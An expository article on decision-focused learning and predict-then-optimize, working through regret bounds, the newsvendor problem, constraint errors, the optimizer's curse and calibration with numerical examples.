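# Decision-focused learning and predict-then-optimize: does training a model for its decisions close the gap between promised and realized performance?

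## Forecasts that feed an optimizer

Predict-then-optimize is a way of making decisions that depend on quantities not yet known. A statistical model forecasts the quantities, and an optimization program then finds the best decision assuming the forecasts are correct. Delivery firms plan routes this way from predicted travel times, retailers order stock from predicted demand, and grid operators schedule power stations from predicted load. Decision-focused learning is a family of methods that train the forecasting model by scoring the decisions it leads to, whereas ordinary training scores the accuracy of its forecasts. It combines machine learning with operations research, the branch of applied mathematics that deals with planning and allocation.

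### The pipeline

*Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) opens with vehicle routing, such as getting a van from a depot to a customer, because a firm may solve this problem several times a day, each time with a new forecast for every road in the network.

1. The firm collects the features x, meaning whatever it can observe before the van leaves: the hour, the weather, holidays, current traffic.
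2. A prediction model h turns the features into a forecast ĉ = h(x), a list with one travel time for each stretch of road.
3. An optimizer takes ĉ and returns the route with the shortest total predicted time. The usual symbol for this decision is w*(ĉ).
4. The van drives, and the true travel times c emerge. The firm pays for the time the van really spent on the road.

A route can be written as a list of numbers, w, with a 1 for each stretch of road the van uses and a 0 for each stretch it does not. The product c·w is the route's total travel time. The feasible set, S, consists of the lists that form an unbroken path from depot to customer.

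Suppose the forecast gives 30 minutes by the ring road and 34 through the town, so the optimizer chooses the ring road. That morning the ring road takes 41 minutes, and the route through the town would have taken 36. The modeled value of the decision, ĉ·w*(ĉ), is the forecast 30 minutes, and the realized value, c·w*(ĉ), is the actual 41 minutes. Regret is how much better the firm could have done if it had known the true times, here 5 minutes. Disappointment is how far results fall short of the modeled value, averaged over many cases. This trip contributes a shortfall of 11 minutes to that average.

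### Why the average is enough for a linear problem

Most of the theory concerns minimizing c·w over a fixed set S that the planner knows in advance. This form covers shortest paths, matching, choosing the top few items from a list, and many scheduling problems. The objective is linear. In a shortest-path problem, this means that doubling a road's travel time doubles its contribution to the total, and no road's contribution depends on another's.

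Linearity brings a large simplification. The planner must choose w before seeing c, so the sensible aim is the lowest expected cost given the features. Since w does not vary with c, it comes out of the expectation:

E[c·w | x] = E[c | x]·w

The right-hand side contains only E[c | x], the conditional mean, which is the average of c over all cases with the same features. This mean is all the optimizer can use from a forecast. The spread of the travel times does not affect its decision, and neither does any tendency of two roads to jam at the same time.

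The route with the lower mean travel time can be the slower one on most mornings. Suppose the ring road takes a van 20 minutes on nine mornings out of ten and 80 minutes on the tenth, when there is an accident, while the route through town always takes 25. The ring road's mean is 26 minutes, so over a hundred mornings the van would spend 2,600 minutes on it, against 2,500 in town. A forecast of the typical time, 20 minutes, would send the van onto the ring road, which is slower on average. If the features include a live accident report, the conditional mean for the ring road is 20 minutes on clear mornings and 80 on bad ones, so the van should go through town only when an accident is reported.

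The result depends on all of its conditions. If the customer has a deadline of 22 minutes, the objective is no longer linear. The ring road meets the deadline nine times in ten and the town route never does, yet the town route still has the lower mean time. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026), a tutorial on the statistics of the field, shows that the mean is also generally insufficient when part of the decision comes after the uncertainty is resolved. A driver who can hear the traffic news before choosing averages 20.5 minutes, which can't be calculated from the two means, 26 and 25, alone.

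Uncertain constraints are a further difficulty because a plan built on a wrong forecast may be impossible to carry out, for example if a bridge on the route is shut. In their survey *Decision-Focused Learning*, which compares eleven training methods on seven problems, Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023) assume that the planner knows the constraints. They note that almost all the work they review does the same.

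### The newsvendor, where the average misleads

The standard counterexample is the newsvendor problem: how many newspapers should a seller order for tomorrow, when demand is uncertain and unsold copies are worthless by evening? Let each copy cost k, and let each sale missed for want of stock cost p, with p larger than k. If the seller orders w copies and demand turns out to be D, the total cost is

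k·w + p·max(D − w, 0)

Each additional copy costs k for certain and saves p only if demand exceeds the stock already ordered. The seller should therefore add copies until p times the probability of running out falls to k. At that point, the probability that demand is no greater than the order is (p − k)/p. The best order is thus a quantile of demand, a level that demand does not exceed with a given probability, and the costs alone determine which quantile.

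In a numerical example, copies cost 1, a missed sale costs 4, and demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 50 and 150. An optimizer that treats the mean forecast of 100 as certain orders 100 copies, and the seller's average cost is 150. The formula gives the 75th percentile, 125 copies, which lowers the average cost to 137.5. The forecast was the exact mean, but it still led to the wrong order. If a missed sale cost only 1.25, the right order would be the 20th percentile, 70 copies, so the best order can be above or below the mean.

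Real costs are often far more lopsided. In *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*, Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017) scheduled electricity generation with a penalty of 50 per unit of shortage and 0.5 per unit of excess. A grid operator with these costs wants to schedule well above expected demand.

Gneiting (2009) argues in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that a request for a point forecast is incomplete unless the forecaster knows either the scoring function or the statistic wanted. Squared error is one of the scores that reward reporting the mean. Scores that penalize each unit of error at one constant rate when the forecast is too high and another when it is too low reward reporting a quantile. A newsvendor can therefore correct the order without any decision-focused method, by training the forecaster on a score that targets the 75th percentile.

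That repair is not always possible. Liu describes counterexamples with several products in which no single set of demand figures, treated as certain, leads the optimizer to the best order. In those cases, the forecaster has to supply a probability distribution, and the optimizer minimizes average cost over it. Operations researchers call this stochastic programming, the setting in which Donti and colleagues work.

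### Two ways to train the model

Two-stage training is the standard practice. An analyst gathers past cases, each a pair of features xᵢ and true costs cᵢ, and fits h to minimize a measure of forecast error, usually the average squared error. The analyst passes the model's forecasts to the optimizer only after training. Mandi and colleagues call this approach prediction-focused learning, and other authors call it "estimate-then-optimize".

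Decision-focused learning uses the same past cases and the same optimizer, but it chooses h to minimize what the resulting decisions would have cost:

(1/n) Σ cᵢ·w*(h(xᵢ))

For each past morning, the training procedure forecasts the travel times, solves for the route, and looks up how long that route really took. It then adjusts the model to reduce the average time. Many papers subtract the time of the best route on each morning, which turns the score into average regret. Liu points out that this doesn't change which model scores best, because the best achievable time doesn't depend on the forecast. The look-up requires a record of travel times on every road, including those the van never took, and firms don't always have one.

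Once training ends, the system runs exactly as a two-stage system does, with a forecast followed by an optimization. A policy network, by contrast, maps features to decisions without a forecast. Donti and colleagues tried one on their grid problem and found that it could not adequately learn the limits on how fast generation may change from hour to hour. An optimizer enforces such limits automatically.

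For a linear problem, the optimizer needs only the conditional mean, which training on squared error already targets. Decision-focused training is therefore unnecessary if there is enough data and the model family contains the true relationship. Liu adds that two-stage training can even learn more efficiently in this case, because passing forecasts through the optimizer discards much of the information in the data. A perfect forecast also gives a perfect decision, regardless of how the model was trained.

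Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe (2018), in *Melding the Data-Decisions Pipeline*, base the argument for decision-focused learning on which errors a model makes. Any model of a complicated subject makes errors, and training accepts some to avoid others. Training on squared error makes this tradeoff without regard to the decision, so a model may use its limited flexibility to fit roads that no sensible route would take. The problem is most serious when the model is misspecified, meaning that its family does not contain the true relationship, as when a straight line is fitted to a curve.

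Papers use several names for largely the same idea, including "end-to-end learning", "task-based learning", "decision-aware learning", "predict+optimize" and "smart predict-then-optimize".

### Where the idea came from

Yoshua Bengio published an early version of this idea in 1997, before the current wave of papers. The text also circulated as a working paper, Bengio (1998), *Using a Financial Training Criterion Rather than a Prediction Criterion*. He had trained a small neural network to predict stock returns and noticed that its squared error fell steadily while the trading profits rose and fell. So he joined the network to a trading module and trained both on profit after transaction costs. On 35 Canadian stocks, over a six-year test period, the jointly trained system returned 14.2% a year on average, compared with 9.7% for the network trained on squared error and 6.8% for buying and holding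 all the stocks. Some of the gain may come from a better trading rule, because the jointly trained system learned its trading parameters, whereas Bengio set the thresholds by hand for the rule used with the squared-error network.

Donti and colleagues, who call Bengio's paper a "philosophical predecessor" of their own, report that nearly all the follow-up stayed within finance for about twenty years. In 2017 they trained a network through a full stochastic program. On the grid problem, it cut the operator's cost measure by 38.6% relative to a network trained for accuracy, even though the accuracy-trained network forecast the load better. Elmachtoub and Grigas were working at the same time on linear objectives. They defined regret as a training loss, showed why it is hard to minimize directly, and derived a more tractable substitute, SPO+; the journal version of their paper came out in 2022.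 Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe, in a 2019 conference paper, extended the approach to discrete choices such as matching and selecting items. The decision-trained networks were less accurate by standard measures in most of their tests, but they usually produced better decisions. On a matching task built from citations between scientific papers, a two-layer network scored 6.15 after decision-focused training and 3.49 after two-stage training.

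All of these comparisons set one decision against another, but a planner usually also wants to know whether the plan will perform as well as predicted. An optimizer searches a large set of options for the one with the best forecast, and an option can rank first because it is good or because its forecast errs in its favour. The modeled value of the chosen option therefore tends to exceed its realized value. One proposed remedy is mild optimization, which means choosing a decision that is good according to the model without pushing all the way to the model's optimum. Decision-focused learning could make this restraint unnecessary, since it trains on realized results. However, the score it minimizes contains only the true costs cᵢ, not the predicted cost of the chosen route, which is the number the planner will read. The question is whether training a model for its decisions still closes the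 gap between promised and realized performance, and by enough to weaken the case for mild optimization.

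## How a prediction error becomes a decision error

An optimizer uses a forecast to rank the available decisions and selects the top one. A forecast error therefore does no harm unless it changes which decision ranks first.

Suppose a van can take route A, which costs 10, or route B, which costs 14. The firm knows the cost of A but has to predict the cost of B. A model that predicts 9 for route B is wrong by 5. The optimizer picks B, and the firm pays 14 when it could have paid 10, so its regret is 4. A model that predicts 40 for route B is wrong by 26, but the optimizer picks A and the regret is zero. Squared error is 25 for the first forecast and 676 for the second, so training for accuracy strongly favours the first forecast, even though it leads to the more expensive route.

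The same thing can happen across a whole dataset. In Liu's example, one route always costs 1 and the other's cost depends on a feature x, such as the weather. The van should switch routes when x is about 1, because the average cost of the uncertain route crosses 1 there. The straight line with the smallest squared error crosses 1 at an x of about 4, so a firm that relies on it takes the wrong route whenever x is between 1 and 4. Another line fits the data much worse but crosses in the right place, so its decisions are nearly optimal.

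### Cones of cost vectors

A forecast for the two routes can be plotted as a point, with the cost of A on one axis and the cost of B on the other. The two costs are equal along the diagonal. Route A is the better choice on one side of it and route B on the other. A forecast error leads to the wrong choice only if it puts the forecast and the true costs on opposite sides.

Larger linear problems work the same way. A linear objective always has a best decision at a corner of the feasible set S, meaning a point that does not lie between two other points of the set. In a shortest-path problem the corners are the individual routes. For each corner v, the cost vectors that make v the best decision are

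N(v) = { c : c·v ≤ c·u for every other corner u }

Each of these inequalities keeps c on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. Together they define a cone, a region that contains every positive multiple of each of its points. The cones fill the space of cost vectors and overlap only on their boundaries, where two or more corners tie for optimal. Liu notes that the same is true for problems with whole-number decisions, because they also have a finite list of candidates.

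Geometry also gives the amount of error a decision can tolerate. If the optimizer picks v for the forecast ĉ, the distance from ĉ to the boundary where another corner u ties with v is

ĉ·(u − v) / ‖u − v‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The smallest of these distances, taken over all the other corners, is how far the forecast can move before the decision changes. For the forecast (10, 40) it is 30/√2, or about 21. For the true costs (10, 14) it is only 4/√2, about 2.8, so any forecast within 2.8 of the truth leads to the right route.

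Liu uses this distance to decide where more data would help. If an analyst is confident that the true average costs lie within 15 of the forecast (10, 40), the choice of route A is settled. More data on cases like this would improve the forecast without changing any decision, so the analyst should spend the budget on cases close to the point where the best decision changes.

### A limit on regret

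Regret can never exceed the size of the forecast error multiplied by the distance between the decision taken and the best decision. The proof takes four lines. Write ŵ for w*(ĉ), the decision taken, and w for w*(c), the best decision under the true costs. By definition,

regret = c·ŵ − c·w = c·(ŵ − w)

Adding and subtracting ĉ·(ŵ − w) gives

regret = (c − ĉ)·(ŵ − w) + ĉ·(ŵ − w)

The last term is the predicted cost of the decision taken minus the predicted cost of the best decision. The optimizer chose ŵ because it had the lowest predicted cost, so this term is zero or negative. Dropping it can only make the right-hand side larger:

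regret ≤ (c − ĉ)·(ŵ − w)

Finally, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the product of two vectors is never greater than the product of their lengths:

regret ≤ ‖ĉ − c‖ · ‖ŵ − w‖

With the forecast of 9 for route B, the prediction error has length 5. The two routes, written as the lists (1, 0) and (0, 1), are √2 apart, so the bound is 5√2, or about 7.1. The actual regret is 4. The dropped term was −1 because the forecast for route B was 1 lower than the forecast for route A.

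No two feasible decisions can be further apart than the diameter of the feasible set, so regret is also at most that diameter times the forecast error. Accurate forecasts are therefore sufficient for good decisions, because regret must shrink to zero as the forecast error does, but they aren't necessary. With the forecast of 40, the diameter version of the bound allows a regret of about 37, but the actual regret is zero because the forecast still leads to the best decision. A large forecast error is thus a poor guide to regret, and a planner can't use the bound to determine which of two imperfect models will lead to better decisions.

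The third line of the proof multiplies the prediction error by the difference between two decisions, so an error common to both cancels out. For example, a model that predicts 30 for route A and 34 for route B still picks the right route if both predictions are off by 20 in the same direction.

### The shape of regret

Multiplying every predicted cost by the same positive constant does not change how the decisions rank, so regret stays the same. Regret therefore does not measure whether the predicted costs have the right scale, which affects the modeled value of a decision.

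Regret is also asymmetric, meaning that it can change when the forecast and the truth are swapped. Predicting 9 for route B when the truth is 14 gives a regret of 4. Predicting 14 when the truth is 9 keeps the van on route A at a cost of 10, which gives a regret of 1. The squared error is 25 in both cases.

Regret is a piecewise constant function of the forecast. It is constant inside each cone and can jump at the walls. In the example, regret is 4 for any route B forecast below 10 and zero for any forecast above 10. A small change to a model therefore usually leaves its regret unchanged, which makes regret hard to use as a training loss.

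Liu proves, however, that regret never falls as a forecast moves away from the truth in a fixed direction. The forecasts of 9 and 40 don't contradict this, because they err in opposite directions.

The costs in the example were fixed, but real costs vary between cases with identical features, so even a perfect model leaves some regret. In the earlier ring-road example, a model that knows the mean times sends the van through town every day, at an average of 25 minutes a trip. Knowing each morning's traffic in advance would cut the average to 20.5 minutes, so the average regret is 4.5 minutes, and no model can reduce it without accident reports. A model that forecasts the ring road's typical time instead of its mean adds 1 minute of regret. Liu shows that average regret in a linear problem is always the sum of a part due to missing information and an excess due to the model. The excess is the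 regret that the model's forecast would cause if the true costs equaled their conditional mean.

### Why mistakes near a wall are frequent but cheap

When the true mean costs lie close to a boundary where the best decision changes, a small forecast error can lead to the wrong decision. But the two decisions cost nearly the same there, so choosing the wrong one adds little cost. *The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization* (Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith, 2026) works out how these two effects combine.

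Suppose route A costs 10 every morning, while route B's expected cost varies uniformly between 5 and 15 from morning to morning. If the model always underestimates B's expected cost by ε, the van takes the wrong route only when B's true expected cost is between 10 and 10 + ε, which happens on a fraction ε/10 of mornings. The average loss on those mornings is ε/2, so the average excess regret over all mornings is ε²/20. Halving the error from 2 to 1 therefore halves the share of misrouted mornings, from 20% to 10%, and cuts the average excess regret to a quarter, from 0.2 to 0.05.

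Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues prove that this holds for linear problems in general. If ε is the size of the forecast errors, then for small ε

average excess regret ≈ (ε²/2) · κ

The number κ, called the curvature, is the sum of contributions from all the walls. A wall contributes more when many cases lie near it, when the decisions on its two sides are far apart, and when the forecast errors point across it, since an error parallel to the wall doesn't move the forecast to the other side. Places where three or more cones meet add only an amount of order ε³, which is negligible for small errors.

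The proof requires the true expected costs to be spread smoothly over the cases, and the error to vary smoothly as well. If route B had an expected cost of 10.5 every morning, underestimating it by 0.4 would do no harm, but underestimating it by 0.6 would add 0.5 to the expected cost each day. A firm that repeatedly faces the same near-tie therefore can't rely on the averaging.

In simulations with two million random cost vectors and three simple feasible sets (a triangle, a pentagon and a cube), the measured exponent was between 1.980 and 2.016, close to the theoretical value of 2. The agreement worsened as the errors grew. These tests confirm the algebra under conditions chosen to satisfy its assumptions, but they do not show how small a real forecaster's errors must be for the rule to apply.

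In a further experiment using Californian electricity prices, a battery operator buys power in cheap hours and sells it in expensive ones, based on a price forecast averaged from simulated scenarios. The researchers compared two sources of noise with the same total variance. One moved all 24 hourly prices up or down together by about $1.88 per megawatt-hour. The other moved peak prices by about $3.04 and off-peak prices by about $2.53 in the opposite direction. The battery earns its money from price differences, so noise that changes the gap between peak and off-peak prices matters more than a common shift. With the total number of scenarios fixed, giving more of them to the cases with the more decision-relevant noise reduced regret by 30.8% compared with an equal split.

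These results concern linear problems, in which decisions jump from corner to corner. If the objective is strictly convex (curving upward in every direction), the best decision usually changes gradually with the forecast. Lee, Jin and Lee (2026) show in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* that many forecast errors still do not affect the decision. For example, an investor who balances expected return against risk and must invest exactly 100% of a fund will choose the same portfolio even if the forecast return for every asset is 2 percentage points too high. Overestimating the return of only one asset usually leads the investor to put more money into it. Lee and colleagues prove that the gradient of regret, the direction in which regret rises fastest, is the forecast error with the irrelevant part removed and the rest rescaled by the curvature of the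 objective. This holds while the same constraints remain binding.

### When the error is in a constraint

In the cases so far, a wrong forecast led to a decision that was too expensive but still possible. A wrong forecast of the constraints can produce a plan that can't be carried out.

Suppose a van holds 100 parcels, and sending one van costs 200 while sending two costs 350. Demand averages 95 parcels and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 80 and 110. A planner who treats the average as certain sends one van, which is too small on one day in three. This is why Liu warns against replacing an uncertain limit with its average. The planner has to decide how often a plan may fail, and can't work that out from the average alone.

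Errors in the constraints, unlike errors in the costs, move the corners of the feasible set, so the optimizer may pick a corner that lies outside the true set. The best decision in a linear problem normally meets some constraints with no slack, so even a tiny error in the wrong direction makes the plan infeasible. The bound on regret no longer applies, because its proof assumes that the chosen decision and the best decision are both feasible.

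Regret can become meaningless when the chosen plan is unworkable. On a day with 108 parcels, the cheapest workable plan uses two vans and costs 350. The one-van plan fails, but its nominal cost is 200, so its regret is −150 and it appears to beat the true optimum.

*Predict+Optimize for Packing and Covering LPs with Unknown Parameters in Constraints* (Hu, Lee and Lee, 2022) measures regret after the plan has been repaired and adds a penalty for the repair. If the firm can call out a second van late for an extra 100, the repaired plan matches the best plan, so the regret is just the penalty of 100. The repair and its penalty depend on the application, and some failures can't be repaired.

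A planner can also add a safety margin. *Smart Surrogate Losses for Contextual Stochastic Linear Optimization with Robust Constraints* (Im, Benslimane and Grigas, 2025) fits a forecasting model, records the size of its errors on held-out cases, and requires each plan to work for every value within, say, the 90% error range around the forecast. For the van, that range runs from 81.5 to 108.5 parcels, so the firm would send two vans every day, although one is enough on two days out of three. The 90% guarantee holds only on average over all cases, so plans for an unusual kind of day may fail more often.

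In *Feasibility-Aware Decision-Focused Learning for Predicting Parameters in the Constraints*, Mandi, Berden and colleagues (2025) build the tradeoff into training. One part of their loss penalizes forecasts that lead to impossible plans, and the other penalizes forecasts so cautious that they rule out the true best plan. A weight between 0 and 1 sets the importance of feasibility. They tested the method on two versions of the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable items that fit within given limits) and on buying ores for brass when the metal content of each ore is uncertain. In the table, the first figure is the share of impossible plans, and the second is the average regret of the remaining plans as a percentage of the best achievable value or cost.

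| Task | Trained for accuracy | Feasibility weight 0.2 | Feasibility weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, unknown item weights | 33.5% / 6.3% | 95.2% / 1.7% | 6.5% / 12.7% |
| Knapsack, unknown capacities | 58.8% / 17.1% | 79.1% / 12.3% | 3.8% / 42.8% |
| Brass production | 53.2% / 16.9% | 79.0% / 8.1% | 17.4% / 48.6% |

Training for accuracy produced impossible plans in a third to more than half of the cases. A high weight on feasibility removed most of them but at least doubled the regret of the plans that worked. The regret figures can mislead because they exclude failed plans. On the knapsack problem with unknown item weights, two rival methods had an average regret of zero, but 99.6% of their plans were impossible. None of the feasibility weights that Mandi and colleagues compared statistically with accuracy training significantly reduced both impossible plans and regret.

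## Regret and disappointment are different gaps

A firm can send its van by the fastest route, with no regret, and still miss the arrival time it promised the customer. The van can also arrive exactly when promised on a route ten minutes slower than another. A method that closes one of these gaps may leave the other unchanged or widen it.

### Two benchmarks for one result

Write z(c) for the lowest cost that any feasible decision achieves when the costs are c:

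z(c) = min c·w, over all w in S

The optimizer picks the decision that is cheapest under the forecast, so the modeled value of its choice is z(ĉ). As before, let ŵ stand for w*(ĉ), the decision taken. On a single trip,

regret = c·ŵ − z(c)

shortfall = c·ŵ − z(ĉ)

and disappointment is the average shortfall over many trips. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

regret = shortfall + z(ĉ) − z(c)

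In the first example, the chosen route was forecast to take 30 minutes and took 41, a shortfall of 11. The best route would have taken 36 minutes, so the regret was 11 + 30 − 36, or 5 minutes.

The term z(ĉ) − z(c) is the error in predicting the best achievable cost, and it can take almost any value. If the firm halves its forecasts, from 30 and 34 minutes to 15 and 17, the van still takes the ring road and regret is still 5, but the shortfall rises to 26. If the firm doubles them, regret is again 5, but the van arrives 19 minutes earlier than predicted. All three models have the same regret, so training on regret does nothing to keep the predicted times close to the real ones.

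When the planner maximizes a value, the signs reverse:

regret = disappointment − (modeled value − best true value)

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, derive this identity for A/B tests, in which a firm tries several versions of a product on random groups of customers and adopts the winner. They call disappointment the "selective" winner's curse and the term in brackets the "global" one. Other authors use the words differently. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, for example, uses "regret" to mean disappointment as defined here, so readers may want to check which benchmark an author means.

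### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that disappointment arises even when every estimate is right on average. Their simplest example has three options, each worth exactly 0. An analyst estimates each value with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then picks the option with the highest estimate, which averages 0.85. The chosen option is worth 0, so the expected disappointment is 0.85, but regret is zero because no other option was better.

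The curse grows with the number of options, but each added option increases it by less. Expected disappointment is 0.56 for two equal options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. A route planner compares far more than ten routes, but many of them share roads and therefore forecast errors, which weakens the curse. Suppose two routes take equally long and each forecast is 10 minutes too high or 10 minutes too low, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one forecast is too low three times in four, and the chosen route takes on average 5 minutes longer than forecast. If both forecasts always err in the same direction, the chosen route's forecast is too low half the time and too high half the time, so the average error is zero.

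The curse also weakens when the options really differ. Suppose the true values are −1, 0 and 1, with the same standard normal errors as before. The analyst now picks the best option 73% of the time. The 2006 paper put the expected disappointment at 0.22, but Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected it to 0.54 after Tim Nieman pointed out an error in their simulation. They did not say what the error was, but the original figure appears to have measured the winning estimate against the value of the truly best option instead of the chosen one. The average of that gap is the term in brackets in the identity above, and it equals expected disappointment minus expected regret. Expected regret here is about 0.32, and 0.54 − 0.32 is 0.22.

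In *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022) estimated the effect of selection outside simulations, using 5,610 highway projects that California's transport department put out to tender between 2000 and 2014. The lowest bidder won 86% of them. The winning bids came to $24.88 billion and the final payments to $27.65 billion, an overrun of $2.77 billion, or 11%. They attribute 67% of the overrun to selection and 24% to a general tendency of bids to be too low, and leave 9% unexplained.

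The department never learns what a losing bidder would have ended up charging, so the split depends on a statistical model. The model assumes that costs follow a log-normal distribution and that bids have the same bias and the same relative noise in every project. The 95% intervals are wide, at 49–82% for selection and 0–45% for general optimism. Still, analyzing only the winners would be worse. In a simulation where general optimism caused 44% of the disappointment, an ordinary regression on the winning options attributed all of the disappointment to general optimism. The department also can't determine its regret from the overrun, because a losing bidder might have overrun by more.

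### What shrinking the estimates can repair

In Smith and Winkler's first example, the options were all equally good. Suppose instead that the true values of three options are independent standard normal draws, and that the analyst estimates each with standard normal noise. The estimates have a variance of 2, so the highest of the three averages 0.85 × √2, or 1.20. Half of that variance comes from the true values and half from noise, so an option with an estimate of v is worth v/2 on average, and the option with the highest estimate is worth 0.60 on average. With perfect knowledge, the analyst would choose the option with the highest true value, which averages 0.85. Average disappointment is therefore 1.20 − 0.60 = 0.60, and average regret is 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25.

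The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is Bayesian. The analyst starts from a prior distribution, a description of how true values vary before any estimate comes in, and uses Bayes' rule to combine it with each estimate. The result is the posterior mean, the average true value among options with those estimates. If true values have mean m and variance σ², and an estimate v has a constant bias η and noise of variance τ², then for normal distributions

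posterior mean = m + σ²/(σ² + τ²) · (v − η − m)

With m and η at 0 and both variances at 1, the formula halves every estimate. The highest estimate then averages 0.60, which matches the chosen option's average realized value, and the average disappointment is zero. But halving the estimates does not change their order, so the analyst picks the same option as before, with the same regret of 0.25.

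Disappointment can also disappear while regret rises. Suppose the analyst splits the data behind the estimates in half, chooses an option using the first half and estimates its value from the second. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer (2019)*, a blog post with short proofs of several of these results, shows that disappointment is then zero, because the errors in the second half had no influence on the choice. But the choice is based on less data. Each half has noise of variance 2, so the chosen option is worth only 0.85/√3, or 0.49, and regret goes up.

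| Case | Modeled value | Realized value | Best true value | Disappointment | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three options all worth 0 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0.85 | 0 |
| True values vary, estimates taken at face value | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Same, estimates halved | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Same, data split in half | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.36 |

Berman and colleagues found a similar conflict in simulated A/B tests. Cross-fitting, a refinement of data splitting, removed bias best when the versions were similar. To keep regret low, they recommend the uncorrected estimates, which use all the data to find the winner.

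Shrinkage changes the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö give an example with two groups of ten options. In the first, true values have a standard deviation of 4, and the estimates are 2 too high on average, with noise of standard deviation 1. In the second, true values have a standard deviation of 1, and the estimates are 0.1 too high on average, with noise of standard deviation 10. The second group usually produces the highest estimate, although the best option is probably in the first.

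Subtracting the average error from each estimate, 2 in the first (accurate) group and 0.1 in the second (noisy) group, removes the bias but lowers the value of the chosen option by about 0.40 on average. This is because subtracting 2 from the accurate estimates makes a noisy estimate even more likely to be the highest. The Bayesian formula gives a weight of 16/17 to the accurate group and 1/101 to the noisy group. A noisy estimate of 20 shrinks to 0.2, while an accurate estimate of 5 shrinks only to 2.8, so the analyst switches options.

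If the prior is right, this switching can't hurt on average. The posterior mean is the expected true value given all the estimates, so the option with the highest posterior mean has at least as high an expected value as any other choice based on the same estimates. In this case, the Bayesian correction lowers both regret and disappointment.

### When regret is smaller than disappointment

An estimate is unbiased if, for fixed true values, its errors average out to zero. A prediction is calibrated if, among all cases with the same prediction, the outcomes average out to that prediction. The raw estimates in the second example are unbiased, since an option worth 1 gets an estimate of 1 on average. They are not calibrated, because options with an estimate of 1 are worth 0.5 on average. Halving the estimates makes them calibrated but biased. A planner knows the forecast but not the true value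 when deciding, so calibration is more useful for judging a promise.

Unbiasedness still gives a useful limit. Suppose that, for fixed true costs c, the forecast ĉ averages c over its errors. The optimizer's choice is the cheapest decision under the forecast, so it looks at least as cheap as the truly best decision w*(c):

z(ĉ) ≤ ĉ·w*(c)

Now average both sides over the forecast errors. The right-hand side becomes c·w*(c), which is z(c), so

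E[z(ĉ) | c] ≤ z(c)

The term z(ĉ) − z(c) in the identity is therefore zero or negative on average, which leaves

expected regret ≤ expected disappointment

Regret is never negative, so expected disappointment can't be negative either, a result known as the optimizer's curse. For planners who minimize average cost over past data, *Optimizer's Information Criterion (2023)* derives the same optimistic bias from Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages of curved functions. It also relates this bias to overfitting in machine learning, where a model fits its training data better than new data.

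The limit is useful because disappointment can be measured from only the predicted and actual times of the routes the van drove, while regret requires a record of every route. If the errors are unbiased in this sense, average regret is between zero and the average overrun. A small average overrun therefore means that average regret is small too, but when the overrun is large, regret could be small or large.

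However, unbiasedness given the truth is a strong assumption for a forecasting model. A misspecified model errs in the same direction every time under the same conditions. Its decisions can have high regret but cause little disappointment, or even turn out better than predicted.

### When disappointment is zero

Suppose instead that the forecasts are calibrated as a whole, so that among all mornings with the same list of predicted times ĉ, the true times average ĉ:

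E[c | ĉ] = ĉ

The optimizer sees the same forecast on all these mornings and so picks the same route ŵ. The average time the van spends on the road is then

E[c·ŵ | ĉ] = E[c | ĉ]·ŵ = ĉ·ŵ

The right-hand side is the predicted time of the chosen route. The shortfall averages zero for each possible forecast, so it also averages zero overall. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö prove the equivalent result for posterior means without assuming a particular distribution. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making (2025)* calls the corresponding guarantee for yes-or-no outcomes "no surprises" and notes that it holds for every loss function.

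The proof does not depend on ŵ being the fastest route. A planner who always took the slowest route, or chose by a fixed rule of thumb, would also get the predicted time on average. With calibrated forecasts, average disappointment is therefore zero however many routes the planner searches.

Regret can remain large even when forecasts are calibrated. In the earlier example with accidents, a forecaster without accident reports predicts the exact averages every morning, 26 minutes for the ring road and 25 for the town. The van takes 25 minutes on average, as predicted, but the average regret is still 4.5 minutes. The earlier limit does not apply here because the errors don't average out for fixed true times. On a clear morning, the ring road takes 20 minutes, but the forecast is always 26.

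The planner in this example uses the forecast as well as anyone could. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability (2025)* includes a theorem that if predictions of a yes-or-no outcome are calibrated, the best way to choose actions from them is to treat them as correct.

The proof relies on linearity, which makes the average value of the objective equal to its value at the average outcome. In the earlier newsvendor example, an optimizer that treats the exact mean forecast as certain orders 100 copies and expects a cost of 100, with no missed sales. The average cost is actually 150, so a calibrated forecast of average demand still produces a disappointment of 50 a day. To avoid it, the seller needs a calibrated estimate of the average cost of each order size, which depends on the whole distribution of demand. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions (2025)*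 defines calibration for such problems by comparing the estimated loss of the chosen actions with their true loss.

### Calibrated on which cases?

Forecasts can be calibrated for each route and still lead to disappointment. Suppose half of all days are wet. Route A takes 20 minutes on dry days and 40 on wet ones, but its model ignores the weather and always predicts 30. Route B takes 25 minutes on dry days and 35 on wet ones, and its model predicts both correctly. Each model is calibrated on its own, since route A does average 30 minutes across all days.

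The optimizer picks the route with the lower forecast. On dry days it picks B, which takes 25 minutes as predicted. On wet days it picks A, which is forecast to take 30 minutes against 35 for B, but the trip takes 40. The van uses route A only when that route's forecast is 10 minutes too low. Disappointment and regret both average 5 minutes a day. The proof fails because it requires the forecasts to be jointly calibrated, but on days when the pair of forecasts is 30 and 35, route A takes 40 minutes on average, not 30.

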